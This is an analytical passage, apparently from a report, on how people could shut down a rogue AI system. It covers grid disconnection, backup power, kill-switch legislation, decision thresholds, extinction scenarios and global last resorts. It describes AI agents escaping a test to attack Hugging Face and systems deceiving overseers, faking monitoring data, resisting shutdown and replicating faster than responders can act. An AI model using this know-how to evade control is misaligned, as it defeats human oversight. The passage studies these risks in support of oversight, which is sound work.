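5. The authorities force network companies to disconnect the system. They have to reach many private companies, a single missed path is a problem, and their legal powers are untested or poorly suited to the task.
6. The utility, grid operator or government cuts the building off from the grid. Backup power may keep it running, or the agent may be using computers outside the United States.

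Officials would need the last step only if the earlier ones had failed. Colgan and colleagues warn that these failures may have a common cause, because a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or feed them false monitoring data. This is a reasonable worry about an AI that acts to avoid being shut down, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

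### When cutting the power would help

According to Colgan and colleagues, people would most want a power cut when a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware they can identify but its developer can't turn it off. This case falls between two extremes. If the developer can still shut down its model, nobody has to cut the power. In an emergency that threatened civilization, officials might disregard the legal and organizational obstacles to cutting it.

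Their example is a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The licence gives the developer no control over the resulting agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into the systems of a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments from them. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Nobody has a complete list of the agent's accounts, so cancelling the known ones is not enough, but its computers are in an identifiable building.

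In such a case, the data centre's operator could turn off the rented machines without affecting the other tenants, which would be faster and more precise than cutting off the building from outside. Colgan and colleagues therefore expect a forced shutdown to go through the courts, and they call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop". The authorities would need to cut grid power mainly if the operator refused to help or had lost control of the building, but then they could not turn off the backup generators either.

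Finding the building may also be harder than in the example. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

The white paper identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail. They include the difficulty of locating the agent, several legal and institutional uncertainties, and backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection.

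### What happens when a data centre loses the grid

Engineers design data centres to survive a power cut. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes two kinds of backup in its *Incident Review*. When the voltage drops, batteries take over instantly and power the computers until a generator starts. Some sites instead use a spinning flywheel, which keeps the electricity flowing until a diesel engine takes over.

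An accident in Virginia on 10 July 2024 triggered these systems at many sites. A part failed on a transmission line, and the line's automatic attempts to reconnect produced six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. However, some data centres count such disturbances and typically switch to backup power after three in a minute. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid, and about 1,260 of those stayed off for hours. According to NERC, the data centres' own controls disconnected them to protect the computers, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of them.

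A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and other eastern states, reports that data centres switched to backup generation after another line failed. This raised the grid voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect. In total, the grid lost about 3,800 megawatts of demand, nearly 4% of what PJM was serving at the time.

Backup power can last much longer than a few hours. A substation fire in 2025 left data centres on backup power for several days, according to Virginia's environmental agency, cited in Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*.

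Nobody in these cases wanted the computers to stop, and nobody blocked fuel deliveries. A determined government could block them and wait for the generators to run out. That might be enough against a system that can't move, but it would give any other system days to leave.

Cutting the power also affects the neighbours. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that after two of the Virginia events, utilities received complaints about flickering lights and strange noises from refrigerators. The president of NERC described the 2024 event as a "five-alarm fire when it comes to reliability".

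The harm from a deliberate power cut depends on how much demand disappears at once. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, breaks the 2024 loss down into about 60 connections at 25 to 30 substations, the largest of which accounted for 85 megawatts. That is less than 0.1% of the demand PJM was serving on the morning of the 2026 event, so the grid could easily absorb the loss of one such site. Cutting off every data centre in northern Virginia to catch one hidden system would be far more dangerous, which is another reason a power cut is better suited to a system on identifiable hardware.

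US grid operators already have some practice in taking data centres off the grid. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that during the hot summer of 2026 the Energy Department repeatedly authorized the operators to make data centres switch to backup generators, including six times for PJM since May. These orders help prevent blackouts, and a data centre can comply without turning off any computers.

Some planned sites will barely depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that would generate most of their own power. A utility could cut off little of their supply. Cutting off their gas might work instead, but backup generators can replace the lost power. When a small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July, it ran on diesel.

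### The race between shutdown and re-establishment

Colgan and colleagues attach a condition to their whole analysis. If a system can re-establish itself on other computers before people detect it and issue a shutdown order, pulling the plug is unlikely to work. Separating the response into stages gives

t_detect + t_locate + t_decide + t_execute < t_re-establish,

where t_re-establish is the time the system needs to resume running somewhere else. Both sides of the inequality count from the moment the system starts to prepare its move.

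Some invented numbers show how much depends on where a system runs. Two systems are equally capable, but one runs in a single building, while the other has already placed copies of its files on computers belonging to several companies:

| Stage | One building | Copies in many places |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Location | 2 hours | 72 hours |
| Decision | 6 hours | 24 hours |
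| Execution | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Total response | 33 hours | 132 hours |
| Re-establishment | 120 hours | 2 hours |
| Outcome | Stopped with 87 hours to spare | Running elsewhere 130 hours before the response ends |

Even with instant detection and an instant decision, the responders would still have 84 hours of work to do against the second system. They would do better to lengthen its re-establishment time, for instance by freezing the accounts that pay for its spare computers.

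The first system is easy to stop only because somebody notices it within a day. If detection took 40 days, about the length of OpenAI's delay in 2026, the system would have been running elsewhere for about five weeks before anyone started looking for it.

Greater capability could change most of these numbers. A better system might hide for longer, find new computers faster or give people reasons to delay. But some limits apply however intelligent the system is. Copying out a model whose files take up two terabytes takes about 4.4 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, and 44 hours if the owner limits outgoing traffic to a tenth of that speed. A system that has lost all its computers can't restart without outside help, such as from another copy or a willing person.

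Preparation can shorten several stages of the response. For detection, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a method from intelligence agencies, whose analysts decide in advance which signs of a threat to look for. Feldgoise and colleagues list what responders need to know before ordering a shutdown, including where the incident comes from, which switch would stop it with the least disruption, and how to contact the switch's owner. A company that keeps this information up to date doesn't have to gather it during an emergency.

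Automation could remove most of the time it takes to decide on a shutdown. Axios reports that OpenAI aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown is easiest to justify for switches that stop a single agent, because a false alarm interrupts only that agent, whereas a broader switch could also interrupt a hospital. Broader switches are slower because more people have to agree to use them. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) notes that the agent might have copied itself elsewhere by the time a court ordered a disconnection.

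### Finding every copy

A shutdown may also succeed at most sites and miss a few. Suppose a system has 50 copies, and searchers find each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that they find all 50 is

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08,

or about 8%. On average, they miss 2.5 copies. To have a 95% chance of finding all of them, they would need to find each copy with a probability of about 99.9%.

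Searching again helps a great deal if the copies stay where they are. A second search that finds 95% of the remaining copies raises the chance of complete success to 88%. If the copies multiply between searches, their number falls over time only when each search comes before they have grown twentyfold, because each search leaves a twentieth of them. If they doubled every hour, searching every four hours would gradually eliminate them because they would multiply by 16 between searches, but searching every five hours would not, because they would multiply by 32.

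These calculations assume that the searchers' mistakes are independent. A company with a complete register of its copies might find all 50 at once. But if searchers overlook a whole type of computer, they will miss every copy on it, and a second search will probably miss the same ones. When OpenAI searched its own systems in July, it at first missed a version.

Missing one copy isn't always a disaster, because a large AI model may be able to do very little without powerful hardware. Finding every copy gets harder as the search area grows, and Vermeer told Hall that a global cut-off would be "an almost impossible thing to do".

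### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

British officials once asked Oly Sourbut, who writes about AI risk, whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. His answer lists six properties, and enough of any one can make a system very hard to unplug. Capability could increase all of them, but people create some of them without any help from the system:

| Property | How it hinders a shutdown | What capability could add | What people do to create it |
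|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | Help with building better AI | Invest in faster computers and quick deployment |
| Imperceptibility | Nobody notices the system's power or harmful aims in time | Deliberate concealment | Build systems they don't understand and leave them unwatched |
| Robustness | Spare parts and copies take over when one fails | Better planning of backups | Design services to survive failures |
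| Dependence | Switching the system off would harm things people value | More usefulness, and so more users | Rely on it without keeping an alternative |
| Defence | The system fights back or deters people from trying | Hacking, persuasion and control of weapons | Give it weapons or legal protection |
| Expansion | The system copies itself or grows | Finding and using new computers | Copy it themselves, or leave computers unrepaired |

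Defence depends most on capability, because a simple program can't argue with the person at the switch or work out how to respond to a new obstacle. Deliberate concealment also takes skill, though a simple program can go unnoticed without deliberately hiding.

Expansion is harder to classify. The Mozi botnet spreads without any intelligence, but a large AI model would depend more on capability to spread, because owners usually protect the computers it needs.

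Robustness and dependence come mostly from people. Software engineers consider a single point of failure a serious flaw, and they plan for someone cutting the power to some of their machines. A model that runs on a service built this way is protected too, whether or not it is intelligent enough to want protection. Sourbut expects developers to seek rapidity and dependence for similar reasons, at least as long as they compete for customers. He thinks imperceptibility, defence and expansion are more likely to come later, from AI systems that understand their own situation.

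For the near future, Sourbut worries most about the harm a shutdown would do to people who rely on a system, including those emotionally attached to it. The users who demanded GPT-4o back are an early example. Economic dependence is growing too. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

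If utilities come to rely on AI to balance the grid, the companies at the last step of the Brown ladder may need AI to disconnect a data centre safely. A utility could avoid this by keeping a manual procedure for disconnecting large customers and having its staff practise it.

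## Who can order a shutdown and whether they would

Every kill switch depends on a person who has the authority to use it and decides to do so. Even a utility that has practised disconnecting a data centre needs someone to give the order. For most large models, the person with that authority works for the company running the model, which can turn off its own service at any time. Governments' powers are much less settled, and in 2026 American lawmakers proposed several ways to extend them.

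### The export order of June 2026

The US government has already caused one company to switch off its best models by restricting them under export law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a one-page letter about two models it had released three days earlier. According to *The Captured Exception*, the letter required a licence before any foreign national could use them, including Anthropic's own non-citizen engineers in California. Anthropic saw no way to comply except to switch both models off for all users worldwide, which it did by midnight.

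A legal order can stop a commercial model within a day if the company obeys. This was an easy case, because few customers could have come to depend on a model in three days. A narrow order can also turn into a broad shutdown. Anthropic might have kept the models running for Americans if it had been able to check every user's nationality.

No hearing or published rule preceded the letter. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Lawfare legal writer Alan Rozenshtein's complaint that the government has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent standard for using it.

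### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would apply to companies that offer others an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to train, at US cloud prices, and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down altogether.

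The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of this, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four things had occurred:

1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
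3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires any harm, so the Secretary could often act before the system hurt anyone. But the power covers only incidents that have already occurred, and somebody has to notice them. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after the company shut down the last version of the model.

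The bill might not have covered that attack anyway. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies only to systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument against an order.

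At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, thinks he may have to reconsider that stance on AI, one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

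### Other bills and other governments

In mid-September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to advance an AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any single senator can stop. Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, reports with approval that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, citing the risks and the need to understand the subject better. The day before Kennedy brought the bill, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the AI bills to move.

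Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*). Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for controlling AI agents. Its sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, complains that nobody can see the agents already running in American networks or verify who built them. A shutdown power alone would not solve this detection problem.

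California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that only asked experts to consider a shutoff and did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Two months later, he released recommendations that would let state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of AI systems they deem dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). That is a much looser trigger than the House bill's four kinds of incident. The recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what happens to them.

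The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes the reason that the superintelligences would come from the United States, so a British switch would not protect Britain from them. This is right about a model running on American computers. It is less convincing for models running in British data centres, which a British authority could order stopped, or for American models used by British hospitals and power companies, which the authority could order to disconnect.

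### Why a company might leave the switch alone

Michael Vermeer of RAND thinks a local switch is technically trivial but doubts that anyone would use it. He told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even in a simple case, because a shutdown would disrupt operations and put the operator at a competitive disadvantage.

Lost revenue is the most obvious cost of a shutdown. To outweigh it, the House bill includes a penalty of up to $20 million for each day that a company defies an emergency order. That is far more than the $1.4 million a day that the smallest covered company's system might earn. But a system that brings in more than $7.3 billion a year earns more than $20 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade its owner to obey. The government could also go to court, and few large companies would openly defy a national-security order. Still, the fine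 is the weakest deterrent for companies with the most popular systems, which are likely to be among the most capable.

Competition adds to this cost. If one company pauses and its rivals don't, its customers can move within days and may not return. A rule that binds every company would reduce this risk, which may be why Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark raised the idea of mandatory kill switches in September. But an emergency order under the House bill would go only to the company whose system caused the incident. Its rivals could still take its customers, so the company would have a reason to classify a worrying event as one it doesn't have to report.

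A shutdown would also hurt customers. McEachran warns that it could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organizations to plan for it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about the House bill. The bill would require a company to tell its users about an order as soon as practicable, but it doesn't guarantee them any warning before the system stops.

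The people in charge also have to act without knowing whether the danger is real. Mark Nitzberg, who proposed the keep-alive signal for chips, told Hall that they might have to decide before they have all the information. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School thinks companies "have no prayer" unless they settle their policies in advance. OpenAI's responders faced such a decision on 27 June, when they saw agents exchanging messages and left the test running.

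### What a false alarm costs

Suppose that shutting down a widely used system would cause a loss of 1 unit, and that a disaster caused by the system would mean a loss of 100. If a shutdown is sure to prevent the disaster, it is worth ordering when the probability of disaster exceeds 1%, which is the ratio of the two losses, as with the narrow and broad switches. If a shutdown would work only half the time, the threshold rises to 2%.

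An official who follows this rule will usually appear to have been wrong. At a probability of 2%, a shutdown prevents an average loss of 2 units and causes a loss of 1, so it is clearly worthwhile, but 98 times out of 100 there would have been no disaster without it. After ten such shutdowns, there is an 82% chance that none of them was necessary. The public would have borne the losses from all ten, and even if one had prevented a catastrophe, that might be hard to prove.

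The harm a wrong decision does to the official may also differ from the harm it does to society. Suppose a needless shutdown would do 1 unit of damage to her career, while a disaster she failed to prevent would do only 5, because many other people would share the blame. If the probability of disaster is *p*, the expected damage to her career is 1 − *p* if she orders a shutdown and 5*p* if she waits. These are equal when *p* is 1/6, so her threshold is about 17%. If the probability is between 1% and 17%, she would be better off waiting even though a shutdown would be better for the public.

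Even a good alarm may leave the probability below the threshold. Suppose that a real danger arises on one day in 10,000, and that a monitor detects 90% of real dangers but also raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the danger is real is

(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9%,

which is just too low to justify a shutdown. If a second monitor of the same quality, making its mistakes independently, also raises the alarm, the probability jumps to about 45%. Two monitors that read the same logs would add much less, since the same misleading entry could fool both.

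Sometimes waiting is the right decision even above 1%. Take a probability of 2% again, and suppose that an hour's investigation would show for certain whether the danger was real. If a real danger has a 10% chance of doing its damage within that hour, waiting costs on average

0.02 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.22 units,

against 1 unit for an immediate shutdown, so the official should investigate. If the chance is 60%, waiting costs about 1.21 units and she should shut the system down at once. The two choices are about equal when the chance is just under half. A faster system therefore justifies a quicker decision on weaker evidence, whether or not it is more intelligent.

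Greater capability raises the threshold if what customers would lose in a shutdown grows faster than the damage the model could do, and lowers it if the damage grows faster. If both double, the threshold stays at 1%.

Public opinion might help an official act sooner. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half said development should be paused. But that support might weaken if a shutdown cut off services people use every day.

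### An off switch for many countries

The British objection that a switch in one country can't stop a system in another is an argument for countries to build one together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, proposed such a switch in 2025. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, its researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher use "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of restricting dangerous AI development and deployment internationally. Governments would build these first and could later use them to coordinate a halt.

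This is broader than a kill switch for one system, since it would stop a whole class of work in many countries. It makes sense to separate the ability to halt from the decision to halt, because governments that disagree about the danger today might still agree that they should be able to stop if the danger became clear. A second paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which Barnett and Scher wrote with David Abecassis, discusses what this ability would require. For example, governments would have to track advanced chips and check what people used them for.

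Much of the first paper lists research questions that somebody would have to answer before such a scheme could work. One of the hardest is who would decide to use the switch. Suppose five governments must all agree, and each has an independent 80% chance of recognizing a real emergency in time. They would act together only 33% of the time. If any one of them could order a halt alone, at least one would almost always act in a real emergency. But if each also had a 5% chance a year of ordering a halt by mistake, there would be a 23% chance of a needless worldwide halt each year.

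A halt would also have to work against undeclared chips and countries that never joined. Monitoring large training projects is easier than monitoring the use of finished models. Governments would need to agree in advance on how to end a halt, because a country that expected a halt to last forever would be slow to start one.

### Objections to kill-switch mandates

Some critics fear the people who would hold the power more than they fear the AI. An official who can switch off a model can punish a company that has offended the government, or shut down a service people use to criticize it. As safeguards, the House bill requires an order to be proportionate to the incident and the Secretary to report it to Congress. The company can also ask the Secretary to reconsider and can go to a federal appeals court. But asking doesn't suspend the order. The company has 48 hours to ask and the Secretary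 has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request counts as refused, so a mistaken order could easily last a week.

The danger of misuse would remain if the House bill were rejected, since the Commerce Department got two models switched off without it. A law with a defined trigger and a right of appeal would be better than a one-page letter, but only if officials had to use it. The bill leaves the export powers in place, so a government that disliked the safeguards could send another letter.

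Other critics worry that a criminal or hostile state could trigger the switch and stop thousands of businesses at once. The risk depends on the design. Under the House bill, the government would hold no remote control. It would order a company to use its own controls, which any company that runs its own servers already has. An attacker could forge an order, but the company could check it by telephone. Nitzberg's keep-alive signal would be a far more tempting target.

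The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes the boldest objection. It opens with a scenario in which an AI disables air traffic control and locks its operators out of their own servers. A badly planned shutdown could do great harm if airports or power grids depended on the system. To address this, the House bill directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and it lists switching to a backup or an earlier version of the system among the possible measures. A backup would help only if it worked and its staff still knew how to use it.

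The German broadcaster DW observes that the Act would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. The Act would let the department inspect a site to verify a shutdown, which would make it harder for a company to disobey secretly. Inspection doesn't help, however, if a company is willing to obey but can't. A company that has published a model's files for anyone to download can stop its own service, but not the copies running on other people's computers.

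## Scenario studies and exercises for the worst case

Nobody has yet had to stop a dangerous AI that has spread to computers around the world, so researchers study this worst case with scenarios and exercises. In a scenario analysis, they describe a sequence of events and check whether each step is possible. In a tabletop exercise, they give people an invented crisis and ask them to respond as officials would.

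Both methods start from assumptions about the AI. If the designers assume that it has already spread to every country, they can learn how officials would respond, but not how likely the spread was. The chance of a disaster that begins this way is

P(*A*) × P(disaster | *A*),

where *A* is the starting assumption. An exercise can only inform the second factor. Officials might fail in twenty runs out of twenty, and the disaster would still be very unlikely if an AI had one chance in a million of reaching the starting point.

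Scenarios are better at testing claims that something can't happen, because one believable scenario refutes them. Failing to find one proves less, since the analysts may have overlooked something, especially if the imagined AI is more intelligent than they are.

### RAND's study of extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND used scenarios to examine whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They didn't count catastrophes with survivors, because even a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the population.

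The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, but could not rule it out for disease. They concluded that deliberate climate change could in principle cause extinction, although it was unclear what AI would contribute, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. To succeed, an AI would need four things:

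1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control of the key physical systems involved.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover the plan in time.
4. The ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail. They also think someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer still opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits highly and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The scenarios can't settle that judgement about which risks are worth taking.

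An AI could meet the second requirement with either human help or generally capable robots, so it wouldn't need robots while it could still persuade people to help. But persuasion can't meet the fourth requirement for long. A succeeding attack would kill the people who run the power stations, and the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to a passage of the study that The Sociable quotes. The AI would then have to keep working without that infrastructure until it had reached the last survivors.

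### Whether an AI in control would need to hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND set the wrong test, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 7,800 inhabitants of the country. If an AI took control of society in a similar way, it could bring about extinction later, by any means and at any pace.

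The Observatory is right that an AI could take control without being able to cause extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that before humanity could lose control, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. It doesn't list surviving without people, so RAND's fourth requirement gives no protection against an AI that keeps people alive to maintain its machines.

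However, the Dutch example doesn't explain how an AI would gain control. Germany had an army in the country, and soldiers can keep fighting when a power station stops. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a route that needs no army, in which companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals, until they can't take them back without risking economic collapse. This route seems more likely, but an AI that manages a port's schedules wouldn't necessarily be able to make the dockers obey an order that would harm them.

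A long rule would also carry risks for the AI. If people had a 2% chance each year of regaining control, an AI that needed ten years to replace its human workers with robots would have an 82% chance of lasting that long, and one that needed 50 years would have a 36% chance. The German occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years, but only with the help of Allied armies, and people under an AI that ruled the whole world would have no outside allies. An AI in control might not need to hurry, but the sooner it could do without people, the safer it would be.

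### Power, cooling, chips and repairs

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably not survive either, because people run the power plants that supply it.

The parts of a data centre would fail at different speeds. Once the batteries and generators run out, the computers stop. If the cooling fails, the chips overheat and shut down, so pumps and fans are nearly as urgent as electricity. The chips can last for years. If 5% of them failed each year and nobody replaced any, half would still work after 13 years. An AI that could maintain its power and cooling might therefore operate on existing chips for a long time.

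Making new chips is much harder. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a supply chain in which no company or country is self-sufficient. American chip designers depend on Asian factories, especially those of the Taiwanese company TSMC. The factories need foreign materials and equipment, including machines that print the finest circuits, for which the Dutch company ASML is uniquely important. A few Korean and American firms supply the memory. An AI would have to keep this whole supply chain running or replace it. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that the dependence would shrink if capable AI needed fewer resources. A model that ran well on ordinary computers would have a very large supply of spare parts.

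Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a milestone for the end of this dependence: an AI population that could survive and keep growing if every human died. She discusses when this might happen with Timothy Lee, who argued in 2023 that AI would need people for maintenance. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, disagree on almost every part of the question:

| | Cotra | Lee |
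|---|---|---|
| When AI could sustain itself | More likely than not within 10 years | Less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance of never |
| What holds back humanoid robots | Mainly their "brains" | Their hands, durability and repair costs as well |
| Knowledge of how to run chip factories | AI can learn it through training and experiment | Much of it is unwritten, and restarting the factories without their staff might take decades |
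| People needed once most physical work is automated | Possibly only thousands | Far more than thousands, perhaps tens of millions |

The jump in robot skill in autumn 2026 supports Cotra on the first obstacle, because general models made existing robot arms much more capable. It is little evidence about durability, though. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out, which would make it useless for most work, however well it was controlled.

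Durability matters as much as production, because the number of working robots a factory can sustain is its yearly output multiplied by the years each robot lasts. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, the supply of high-precision reducers, a kind of gearing, currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That is about 30 times what manufacturers make now, so output would reach the limit in about five years if it doubled every year. Making 500,000 robots a year would sustain 2.5 million working robots if each lasted five years, but only about 42,000 if each lasted a month.

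Lee's other main argument is about jobs scattered across the world. Somebody has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, crawl under a building to connect one, or free a jammed machine at a mine in Chile. A specialized robot might do 99% of the work at the mine, but it would still need a person nearby for the remaining 1%. Companies may never find it worthwhile to automate that last 1%, so AI could remain dependent on people even if nobody planned this as a safeguard.

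MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a stronger incentive in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). When production needs both machines and people, a shortage of people eventually limits output, however many machines a company buys. If robots could replace nearly all skilled labor, they could build more robots, factories and power plants without that limit. The incentive is strongest in places like chip factories, where more output is worth a great deal, and weakest at Lee's telephone poles. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle the poles too, much as general AI models learned many kinds of office work at about the same time.

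The dependence could end gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a scenario in which machines build an industry in space that relies on supplies from Earth at first and needs fewer of them over time. On Earth, Cotra would like someone to track how many people AI needs. She guesses that the number is now tens of millions, and Lee agrees. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with a small group of willing or coerced helpers long before it could do without people altogether.

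Even tens of millions of workers offer less protection than they seem to, because they don't work only for the AI. The power stations that supply data centres also supply homes and hospitals. If staff walked out to cut off an AI's electricity, they would cut off their neighbours' too, so they need a way to disconnect data centres separately.

Cotra's milestone is also stricter than RAND's fourth requirement. A self-sufficient AI population has to keep growing, whereas the AI in RAND's study only has to outlast the survivors. Existing chips and a few thousand robots to maintain its power and cooling might be enough for that, so an AI could meet RAND's requirement years before it reached Cotra's milestone.

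### Three last resorts

If an AI had spread across the world and no longer needed people, officials would have few options. Vermeer told Vox that people discussing such cases "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three of them: an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialized AI. Vermeer chose options that could reach the whole world and that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would be the better choice against an AI in a known place.

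The first option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send out pulses that can damage electronics and power grids on the ground. In Vermeer's example, it would take about 150 detonations to cover a tenth of the world's land with strong enough pulses. Nobody knows how many computers that would disable, and the only way to find out under real conditions would be to do it. Buildings weaken the pulse, and metal siding without windows reduces its strength tenfold.

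The collateral damage would be enormous. The pulses might wreck the power grid but leave well-shielded data centres intact, and other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for an attack and strike back. Since the AI in this scenario doesn't need human maintainers, it might recover from backups while people were still without power. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading further and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt one:

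- **Routing.** The large backbone companies could stop telling other networks where to send traffic. The United States would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and many are abroad.
- **Names.** Twelve organizations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine are American, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this is the most manageable of the three. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would continue for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
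- **Cables.** Staff could disconnect the sites where networks meet and where undersea cables land. There are more than 1,000 such exchange sites and over 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links. Disconnecting the busiest sites would disrupt most traffic, but some would always get through.

Any shutdown that worked would also interrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and many industrial systems. It would contain the AI without removing it, so people would then have to find the copies and coordinate their work without the internet. Responders to the Morris worm faced a smaller version of this problem in 1988, when sites that disconnected themselves were slower to hear about repairs.

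The last option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would search for and delete the rogue AI's copies. The programs that removed Emotet and shut down most of Mozi are modest precedents, but neither botnet could counter them.

Vermeer considers specialized AI highly speculative but more likely to work than the other two options. It should do less damage to infrastructure, and a program built to hunt the rogue AI could use whole data centres while the rogue AI scavenged for computers. But a program independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control. Designers could build a kill switch into the digital vermin, but the rogue AI might find it and use it. This option also requires the defenders' program to be at least as capable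 as the rogue AI.

The options interfere with one another, so combining them would help less than if they were independent. If each had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed 49% of the time. But specialized AI hunters need the internet to reach their targets, and a pulse could destroy the computers the hunters run on. Vermeer therefore suggests using the hunters first, then restricting the internet, and keeping the pulse for last.

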